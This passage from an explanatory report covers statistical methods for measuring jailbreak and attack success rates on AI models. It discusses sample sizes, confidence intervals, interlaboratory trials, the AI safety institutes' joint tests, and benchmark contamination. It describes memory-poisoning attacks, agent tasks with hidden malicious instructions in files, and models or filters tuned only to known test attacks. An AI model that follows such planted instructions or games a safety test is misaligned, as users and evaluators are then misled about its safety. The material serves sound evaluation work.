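The 0.3 is invented, but effects of this size occur in real tests. Miller compared simple standard errors with ones that allow for grouping, using results from Anthropic's models. Allowing for grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large. Because the effect varies this much between tests, a laboratory has to estimate it from its own data.

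One way to do this is the bootstrap. In the example, the laboratory draws 20 goals at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten prompts for each goal it draws. It calculates the success rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the rates. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that poison the memory of AI agents, resamples whole test cases because several queries share each case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with whole questions and their paraphrases. It cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

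### How many prompts it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a new version of the model, with a true success rate of 10%, is really better than the old one at 15%. It should decide how many prompts to use before it starts. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal. For independent prompts, the number needed per model is:

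(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a design effect of 3.7, the laboratory needs about 2,500 prompts per model, covering about 250 goals. With only 200 independent prompts per model, it could reliably detect a fall from 15% to about 6%, but not a fall to 10%.

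Many security tests are smaller than this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, or 200 per model across four tasks. It gives 100 to 500 examples as the typical range in language model safety research. With 50 independent prompts, the simple interval around 15% runs from about 5% to 25%.

The laboratory can save effort by sending the same prompts to both models and comparing the results prompt by prompt, which cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between prompts. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the 680 falls to about 350. The laboratory must keep its results for each prompt, because it can't make this comparison from the two overall rates alone.

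Repeated runs are more useful in such paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded the variation between questions that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's worked examples are tests of ability, so a laboratory should check whether results on its attack prompts show the same pattern.

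### Small samples and results of zero

If none of the 200 prompts succeeds, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which is wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates to measure how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often in smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistical software includes, or a Bayesian interval.

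For 30 successes in 200, the Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6%, so the choice of interval method hardly matters here. For no successes in 200, the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.9%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped questions is also unreliable when data are scarce. With only 20 goals, the 5–25% interval is a rough estimate.

A clean result, meaning one with no successful attacks, can still be good evidence, depending on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, calculates how many prompts a clean result needs. If the true attack success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successful attack in 299 independent prompts is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A clean result on 299 prompts is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%.

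It takes more prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If a model is tested on 138 prompts and never fails, the odds that the higher rate is the true one fall by half. After 458 prompts without a failure, they fall to a tenth of their original value. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure, the number in the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, reduce the odds by less than a quarter. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes independent trials, so a set with many similar prompts would have to be larger still.

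### NIST AI 800-3 and the two kinds of accuracy

The size of the error also depends on which quantity the result is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model performs on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would perform on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

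The same distinction applies to attack success rates. Two laboratories that send the same 200 requests to the same model can leave out the error from the choice of requests, because it is identical for both, and use the column for runs alone in the earlier table. A buyer concerned about future requests needs the last column. A laboratory that publishes an interval should state whether it includes the error from the choice of requests.

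Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, a method that other sciences have used for a long time. A simple version for an attack test would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + prompt effect

Here p is the probability that a prompt succeeds, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which can take any value. Each AI model has a fixed effect. The prompt effects are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the data determine its width. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a statistical model with the same components to compare language models on a literature review task.

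If the model effect is −1.73, an average prompt has a 15% chance of success. A prompt with an effect of +1 has a 32% chance, and one with an effect of −1 has a 6% chance. If the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1, the success rate over all prompts is about 18%, not 15%, because easier prompts raise the average more than harder ones lower it. A laboratory must therefore average over the whole range of prompts instead of converting the model effect directly into a rate.

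Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, illustrates the effect with GPQA-Diamond. The accuracy estimates themselves barely changed, but the intervals did:

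| Quantity | Simple average | Average that uses repeated trials | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Interval much too wide | Valid and much narrower | Not used |
| Generalised accuracy | Valid, widest interval | Valid, narrower | Narrowest, but needs more assumptions |

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer could be confident that one model did better on the benchmark questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

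The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. Their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run than on the logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Keller and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty and found that the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. In an attack test, the same analysis could identify prompts that nearly every model answers, which may be harmless.

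The narrower intervals are reliable only if the model describes the data well. The simple version above assumes that the prompts are an independent sample from a wider population, that their effects follow a normal distribution, and that repeated answers to one prompt are independent once its difficulty is known. Attack prompts may break all of these assumptions. Some sets contain many prompts that never work and a few that always do, which a normal distribution describes poorly. Prompts that share a goal are not independent, so the model needs an additional random effect for the goal. Test writers also don't draw harmful requests at random from everything an attacker might ask, so the wider population is whatever the same writers would have produced with more time. NIST says the method provides some ways to check its assumptions, and laboratories should use them.

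The simple average and its standard error are often enough. They are valid for generalised accuracy, though less precise than a mixed model. A laboratory that tests one AI model with several hundred unrelated prompts probably has little to gain from a mixed model. It has more to gain if it compares many AI models, has grouped prompts, or wants to know why results vary. Keller and colleagues tested only benchmarks with correct answers, but *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses mixed models with a random effect for each prompt to analyse repeated runs on safety benchmarks.

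### Why a worst-case result needs different treatment

All of these intervals describe an average over prompts for attacks that the laboratory ran. A worst-case measure should describe the best attack anyone could run within the stated limits, and the strongest attack the laboratory found gives only a lower bound on that measure.

Croce and Hein's results for the classifier by Pang and colleagues show that an ordinary interval can be badly misleading. One attack left the classifier's accuracy at 89.48%. With 10,000 test pictures, the simple 95% interval for that result would run from 88.9% to 90.1%, but two other attacks reduced the accuracy to zero. The interval would be correct for the first attack but useless as a measure of robustness.

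A confidence interval treats the test items as a random sample of possible attacks. But testers choose attacks they already know, and attackers look for ones the testers missed, so adding more test items would not make the interval reliable.

A laboratory that tries several attacks and reports the highest success rate tends to overstate that attack's true rate. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 15%, and the laboratory measures each one on a separate set of 200 independent prompts. By chance alone, the highest of the ten results will average about 19%. The laboratory can avoid this error by choosing the strongest attack on one set of prompts and measuring its rate on another.

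A failed attack is informative only if the attack would probably have worked on a weaker model. In an example from Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures would provide less evidence than that single one. Testers rarely know these percentages, but they can check that an attack works by running it on a few models with known weaknesses.

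Some researchers try to estimate what a limited test has missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted answer, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the risk when a model handles far more queries. The method requires that the test queries resemble real ones and that the pattern continue beyond the tested range. These conditions may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who invents a new technique would break the first.

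For a worst-case result, the laboratory should list the attacks it ran and their budgets, give the interval for those attacks, and state that the interval does not cover any others. For example, it could report that the strongest of ten listed attacks succeeded on 15% of a fresh set of prompts, with an interval of 10–20% to account for the choice of prompts.

### Reliability as a separate measure

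Variation between runs is both an error to reduce and a property of the model that users may care about. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which four researchers submitted on 31 March, asks NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. NIST's draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement and reports to include the variation on each task.

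They divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system can predict its own failures) and safety (how serious its failures are). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) has since adopted these four and added two, for systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory.

The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the tests with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out another 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

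Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by taking each task's success rate p over the five runs, calculating (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16 with very many runs. Both have the same accuracy, but a developer can repair or block a fixed list of failures much more easily than random ones.

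Consistency was low across all the models, even at a temperature of zero for those that allowed that setting. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, but many were still sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

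An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 for consistency, but with only five runs per task, chance differences between runs would give it an average score of 0.2. The models may therefore be even less consistent than the study reports. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and uses a language model to judge safety violations.

Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks, so their results don't show how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Reporting consistency is at least as important in a security test, because an attacker who keeps trying gains far more from a model whose failures vary between attempts than from one that always fails on the same prompts.

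## Running a trial between laboratories, and checking the laboratories

A laboratory can repeat a test many times without discovering that it uses the wrong chat template, because every run contains the same mistake. Comparing its results with those of other laboratories can expose the error. In an interlaboratory trial, several laboratories independently test the same item by the same written procedure, and a coordinator measures the spread of their results. The usual design comes from ISO 5725, the series of standards on which the earlier definitions of repeatability and reproducibility are based.

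### The ISO 5725 design

For a jailbreak test, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. The coordinator chooses a few models with downloadable weights and with low, middling and high attack success rates, since the spread between laboratories may depend on the rate.
2. The coordinator recruits laboratories like those that will later use the procedure, and not only the most expert ones. Eight to 15 is a common number.
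3. Each laboratory runs the whole procedure several times on each model, with the same staff and equipment and within a short period. The laboratories do not compare results until everyone has reported.
4. The coordinator looks for results that do not fit the rest and tries to find out why.
5. The coordinator calculates the spread within and between laboratories and publishes it with the procedure.

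The calculation rests on a simple model, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out:

result = general average + laboratory effect + run-to-run error

The laboratory effect is the same in every run at one laboratory, while the run-to-run error changes each time. Three variances follow:

repeatability variance = average of the laboratories' own run-to-run variances

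between-laboratory variance = variance of the laboratories' averages − repeatability variance / runs per laboratory

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The subtraction in the second formula is necessary because the averages of identical laboratories would still differ a little by chance.

The coordinator takes the square root of each variance to get a standard deviation, then multiplies it by 2.8 to set a limit for the difference between two single results. Both results vary, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result. About 95% of differences should be smaller than 1.96 times this larger standard deviation, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8.

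### A worked example

Suppose four laboratories each run a jailbreak test five times on the same model, with these invented results:

| Laboratory | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation of its five runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 1.2 points |
| B | 15% | 1.4 points |
| C | 21% | 1.8 points |
| D | 16% | 1.5 points |

The average of the four run-to-run variances is about 2.25, so the repeatability standard deviation is 1.5 points. The general average is 16%, and the laboratories differ from it by −4, −1, 5 and 0 points. The variance of their averages is (16 + 1 + 25 + 0) / 3, or 14. Subtracting 2.25 / 5 leaves a between-laboratory variance of 13.55, and adding 2.25 gives a reproducibility variance of 15.8. The reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of this, about 4.0 points.

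Two runs at one laboratory can thus differ by about 4 points (2.8 × 1.5) before the difference is meaningful. For single runs at two different laboratories, the limit is about 11 points (2.8 × 4.0). If a developer reports 14% and a buyer's laboratory gets 22%, the difference is within this limit, so neither has shown the other to be wrong.

Extra runs would hardly help, because 86% of the variance comes from differences between laboratories. Averaging five runs per laboratory would lower the limit only from 11.1 to 10.5 points. The coordinator would do better to find out what laboratory C does differently.

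ISO 5725 includes checks for outlying results. Cochran's test divides the largest run-to-run variance at any laboratory by the sum of the variances at all of them. Here the result is about 0.36, well below the critical value of 0.63 for four laboratories with five runs each. Mandel's h statistic measures how far each laboratory's average lies from the overall average. Laboratory C is 1.34 standard deviations above it, just inside the limit of 1.42. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties of poroelastic media?*, a trial on soft porous materials, used both kinds of check in 2018.

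If laboratory C made no mistake and only read an ambiguous instruction in its own way, the coordinator should keep its results, even though dropping them would cut the limit for two laboratories from 11 points to 7. Future users may read the instruction as C did. The coordinator should rewrite it and run the trial again.

Four laboratories are also too few for a reliable estimate. If laboratory effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the 11-point limit runs from about 7 to 39 points. With ten laboratories and the same spread, it would run from about 8 to 20. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) compares ways to calculate such intervals by resampling the data.

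Readers also need to know which variance a trial calls "reproducibility". In gauge studies, which manufacturers use to check measuring instruments, the word covers only the between-laboratory variance. By that definition, the reproducibility standard deviation in the example would be 3.7 points instead of 4.0.

The basic method assumes that run-to-run variance is similar in every laboratory. This is reasonable when each result is a success rate over 200 requests and the rates are fairly close. It is less suitable when each result is a single pass or fail, because the variance then depends on the pass rate. For these cases, *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) offers a model based on the beta-binomial distribution. Each laboratory has its own probability of a pass, and its number of passes varies by chance around the number expected from that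 probability.

### Who ran what in the three joint exercises

The international network that published *Best Practice* has also held three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and recorded what each of the ten member institutes did. Their records, together with the reports themselves, give this picture:

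| Exercise | Who ran the models | Independent runs of the same test |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Yes, on two capability benchmarks |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each | Partly |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | UK | None documented |
| July 2025, leakage and fraud | Singapore; France and Korea for variations | No |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Baseline runs only |

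Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any exercise, although both translated and labelled data. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than that of the others.

#### November 2024

The first exercise came closest to an interlaboratory trial, but it measured ability, not security. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the AI safety institutes of the three countries each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

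Singapore at first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on answer length. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%.

If the other two figures did not change, the standard deviation between the institutes fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points. The first value better indicates how much laboratories working alone would disagree, because they could not compare logs with each other. Three results are too few for either value to be precise.

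On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. That spread does not measure reproducibility, because the institutes did not follow the same procedure.

#### February 2025

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 handled harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The repeat runs could have made this a small interlaboratory trial of a safety test, but the main findings use Singapore's results from a single run per language and do not compare them with the repeats.

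Institutes mostly labelled the answers in their own languages, which makes differences between languages hard to interpret. If French answers look safer than Korean ones, the model may have behaved differently or the annotators may have applied different standards. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content. In one of the remaining cases, English and French annotators disagreed about whether similar answers were detailed enough to be harmful.

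Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so a request meant to test copyright violation was no longer valid. A test procedure for several countries therefore has to state which country's law applies.

The exercise also compared a judge model's verdicts with human annotators' labels. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one set of Japanese answers, 400 from each of two models, the judge flagged 41 of the 81 answers from one model that annotators found unacceptable, and 11 of 30 from the other. It flagged no answers that annotators found acceptable. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their labels.

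#### July 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email, and ran each combination of model and language once. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction or left out information it needed to act safely.

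Human annotators and two judge models then decided whether the agent had acted safely. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually more lenient than the annotators.

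Nine countries or regions took part, but the main results in this strand come from one laboratory's runs, which the participants divided up to analyse. This was therefore not an interlaboratory trial, and the results cannot be used to estimate how much another laboratory's runs would have differed. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English answers. Those checks could have measured how well laboratories agree on scoring, but the main findings do not include an agreement rate.

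The cybersecurity strand was better designed for this purpose. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models, labelled E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier Intercode tasks. Each task asks an agent to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding something. To check that their set-ups were consistent, the three institutes used a baseline of ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, but the main report does not give each institute's results. Each institute then varied different settings.

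The choice of benchmark affected success far more than anything else. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Changes to the prompt had no significant effect overall, although one variation lowered Model F's success rate on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%.

The report contradicts itself about which model got worse at higher temperatures. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E did, with an average Intercode score about 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. Its summary of findings and UK AISI's web page say it was Model F. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it includes the data and a likely reason why Model F didn't get worse, which is that its other sampling settings already kept it from choosing unlikely words.

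These effects are hard to separate from differences between the laboratories. The institutes' statistical model has terms for the benchmark, task, model, temperature, prompt, tools and token limit, but none for the laboratory. If only one institute varied the temperature, a quirk of its set-up could look like an effect of temperature.

Results also varied widely between attempts. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 39. If each of the 45 tasks had an even chance of success, two identical laboratories making one attempt per task would typically differ by about five tasks, or 6 percentage points, by chance alone. With ten attempts per task, they would typically differ by about 2 points. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

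One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory using the task would have the same mistake, so an interlaboratory trial might not reveal it. In another task, an agent failed to download a file that was available through an ordinary browser. This fault probably came from the computing environment, and a trial could reveal it if other laboratories had working connections.

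### What a full trial would need

By early December 2026, no one seems to have published a completed interlaboratory trial of an AI robustness or security test with the reproducibility variance calculated from independent runs. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise from the network by October. The ISO formula does appear elsewhere in AI research. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026) includes it in a library of measures of medical data quality.

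The network's exercises already had many elements of a full trial, but a full trial would need every laboratory to produce its own answers from the model. Laboratories that only label outputs produced by another can help measure scoring error, but they add no independent result. Adan and colleagues recommend, for a different reason, that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models. They are concerned that institutes without it cannot choose, run or repeat an evaluation on their own terms.

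The trial should also include at least one reference model, a fixed model with an agreed test result. If a laboratory's result for it differs greatly from the agreed one, the coordinator can look for a fault in that laboratory's set-up before interpreting its other results. A first trial has no agreed result, so the coordinator would have to set one from that trial's results.

The coordinator should publish the analysis plan before the first run. The plan should state which result counts, how to treat missing attempts, and when to exclude a laboratory. After the 2024 exercise, the three institutes discussed registering experiments in advance. Laboratories can debug their code together once all the results are in, as the institutes did, but the coordinator should publish the figures from before and after debugging.

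Cost is a serious obstacle. Under the specimen jailbreak procedure given earlier, one run produces 10,000 answers, and people may have to read up to 2,300 of them. Five runs on each of three models would mean up to 34,500 readings per laboratory. Two runs per model would cut this to 13,800. When most of the variance lies between laboratories, as in the worked example, money is better spent on more laboratories than on extra runs at each one.

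The coordinator can also ask every laboratory to score one shared file of saved answers. Disagreement on this file can come only from scoring. If this disagreement accounts for most of the spread in the trial's results, the scoring rules need revising. If the laboratories agree on the shared file but not on their own runs, the difference probably comes from the software, the settings or the computers.

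### Accreditation

An interlaboratory trial tests the procedure, but buyers also need to know whether a particular laboratory can carry it out. Accreditation is meant to show this. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to be impartial, use valid methods and competent staff, keep equipment fit for use, evaluate the uncertainty of their results, and monitor the quality of their work. A national accreditation body inspects the laboratory and accredits it for a stated list of tests.

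In an AI laboratory, "equipment" would include the judge model and the attack software. The laboratory would have to record their versions, check them before use, and retest them after an update. It would also have to train and assess the people who label answers. If the model's developer is the client, the laboratory would need to show how it protects its findings from the developer's influence.

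Without a common test, accreditation does not ensure that laboratories' results are comparable. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to develop its own method if it validates that method, so two accredited laboratories could each competently run a different jailbreak test. Buyers should check which tests the accreditation certificate lists, not just look for the logo.

Schemes specific to AI have so far concentrated on other matters. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations' AI management systems. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues for outside evaluators, is closer to testing. Adan and colleagues describe it as setting minimum conditions for an evaluator's resources, access to the model, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still get a result that no other laboratory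 can reproduce.

### Proficiency testing and reference models

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. The usual score is:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the assessment

A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a score beyond 3 calls for action.

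Suppose a reference model has an assigned attack success rate of 16%, and the organiser uses the 4-point reproducibility standard deviation from the worked example. A laboratory that reports 21% scores 1.25 and passes. Any result from 8% to 24% would pass, which is too wide a range to be useful. The organiser should not make the proficiency test easy because reproducibility in the trial was poor. If it decides that buyers need closer agreement, it could set the standard deviation at 2 points, and the laboratory that reported 21% would score 2.5 and get a warning.

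AI models have a major advantage over physical test items because their weights can be copied exactly and a checksum can confirm each copy. An organiser who sends out water samples, for example, has to make sure that every bottle contains the same water and that it does not change in the post.

The assigned value is harder to set. The organiser of a water trial can add a known amount of fluoride to pure water, but nobody knows how to give a language model an attack success rate of exactly 16%. The value has to come from a group of experienced laboratories, so it could include a mistake they all make. It also applies to only one procedure, so changing the number of attempts from 50 to 10 would require a new value.

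A set of reference models works better than a single one. A weak model shows whether the laboratory's attack software works but may not show whether the judge wrongly flags harmless answers, so the set also needs a resistant model. The models in the set should resemble those the laboratory normally tests, because success on an old chat model is weak evidence that the laboratory can properly test a model that reasons at length.

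Laboratories may take special care with a model they recognise as a test item, or look up its published result. The organiser could disguise the model by training it a little further, then measure its new result in private. No proficiency testing scheme for attacks on AI models seems to exist yet. A small one would need little more than a few models, a confidential set of requests and an organiser whom the laboratories trust.

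### The comparison with cryptography

Laboratories that check encryption products can use known correct answers instead of an agreed average. In NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, the tester checks whether a product carries out an approved algorithm correctly by supplying inputs and comparing the product's outputs with the right answers. The standard for AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm, includes an example in which a given key and message must produce an output beginning 69c4e0d8. A product fails if even one digit is wrong, so two competent laboratories should never disagree about the result.

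A jailbreak test has no fixed set of correct outputs, unlike a test of AES encryption, where the standard defines the correct output for every key and message. Many different replies to a harmful request are acceptable, and people may disagree about the borderline ones. The model may also reply differently when it gets the same request again.

Validation shows that a product follows the algorithm, but the algorithm itself may still be easy to break. A perfect implementation of DES, an older algorithm, would give every right answer, yet in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. People trust AES because cryptographers have tried for many years to break it and failed. Attacking a model is more like the cryptographers' work than like validation, and it can never end with a complete list of right answers.

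Cheating is also easier to prevent in cryptography than in jailbreak testing. A cryptographic validation service can automatically generate new inputs and calculate the correct outputs, so memorising old ones does not help. For jailbreak testing, people have to write and check the new requests.

Fixed answers can still test a laboratory's software. The coordinator could supply a dummy model, a small program that returns stored answers to the 200 requests. If the stored answers are harmful for exactly 32 requests and the judge's correct verdicts are known, the laboratory must report 16%. Any other figure means it has lost answers, cut them off, misread them or counted them wrongly. A similar check with mathematics answers could have caught the answer-extraction fault in the 2024 exercise before anyone compared results. For tests of agents, the coordinator can supply a known solution to each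 task and require the laboratory to confirm that the solution works in its own environment. This would have exposed the failed download in the 2025 exercise, and probably also the wrong file name if the solution followed the task's instructions literally.

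## Keeping the test valid as models and attackers change

A laboratory can pass all these checks and still report a misleading result because the test is out of date. Suppose a developer's chat model has an attack success rate of 20% on a public set of 200 requests in 2026, and its successor has a rate of 5% on the same set in 2028. The two figures are comparable because the requests did not change, but the developer had two years to train its models to refuse them, and attackers can use different ones. The newer model may be much harder to attack, or it may only have learned to refuse those 200 requests.

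Writing new test requests every year would stop developers from training on them in advance, but a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 5% might then only mean that the new requests were weaker. A standard therefore needs a way to update the test while keeping results comparable with earlier ones, and a way to tell when an update is due.

### Test items in the training data

A model looks better than it is if it saw the test items during training. It gets more items right on an ability test, and on a jailbreak test it may refuse the listed requests while still answering similar ones.

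The clearest sign of a leak is a model that writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this sign in four base models, which can continue a text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it write past the point where it would normally stop. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options, and the reference answer.

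| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE had the highest average before the correction and the lowest after it. On one programming problem, it copied a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original.

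Marking every leaked item wrong is a harsh correction, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, the share of problems that did not leak. The check can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more tests, but the check flagged only 6.1% of its items as leaked for ERNIE, probably because the reference solutions are different.

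Finding a leak does not show how much it raised the score, so *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by causing leaks on purpose. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so exactly one copy was trained on each fact. Across two models and two programming languages, training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

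Real leaks may have larger or smaller effects, since Singh's facts were arbitrary and each appeared 64 times in training. An organiser cannot repair a leaked test by rewording its tasks, because rewording hardly reduced the gain from the leak. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after a paraphrase, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after a change to the structure of the task.

Developers cannot fully remove a test from their training data by deleting exact copies of its items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of the items may remain. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even a test with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's outputs.

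### Defences tuned to known attacks

A developer can also tune a defence to well-known attacks without training on the test items. A large drop in performance on new attacks of the same kind is a sign of this.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filter models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

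However, the two sets of prompts differed in makeup and style. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a gap of more than 30 points without any tuning. This makes the 26-point gap for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B weak evidence of contamination. The share of harmless prompts cannot explain Qwen3Guard's result, because the same totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research matters, and a filter may do badly on an unfamiliar style even if it never saw the public prompts. Young accepts that the gap does not prove contamination.

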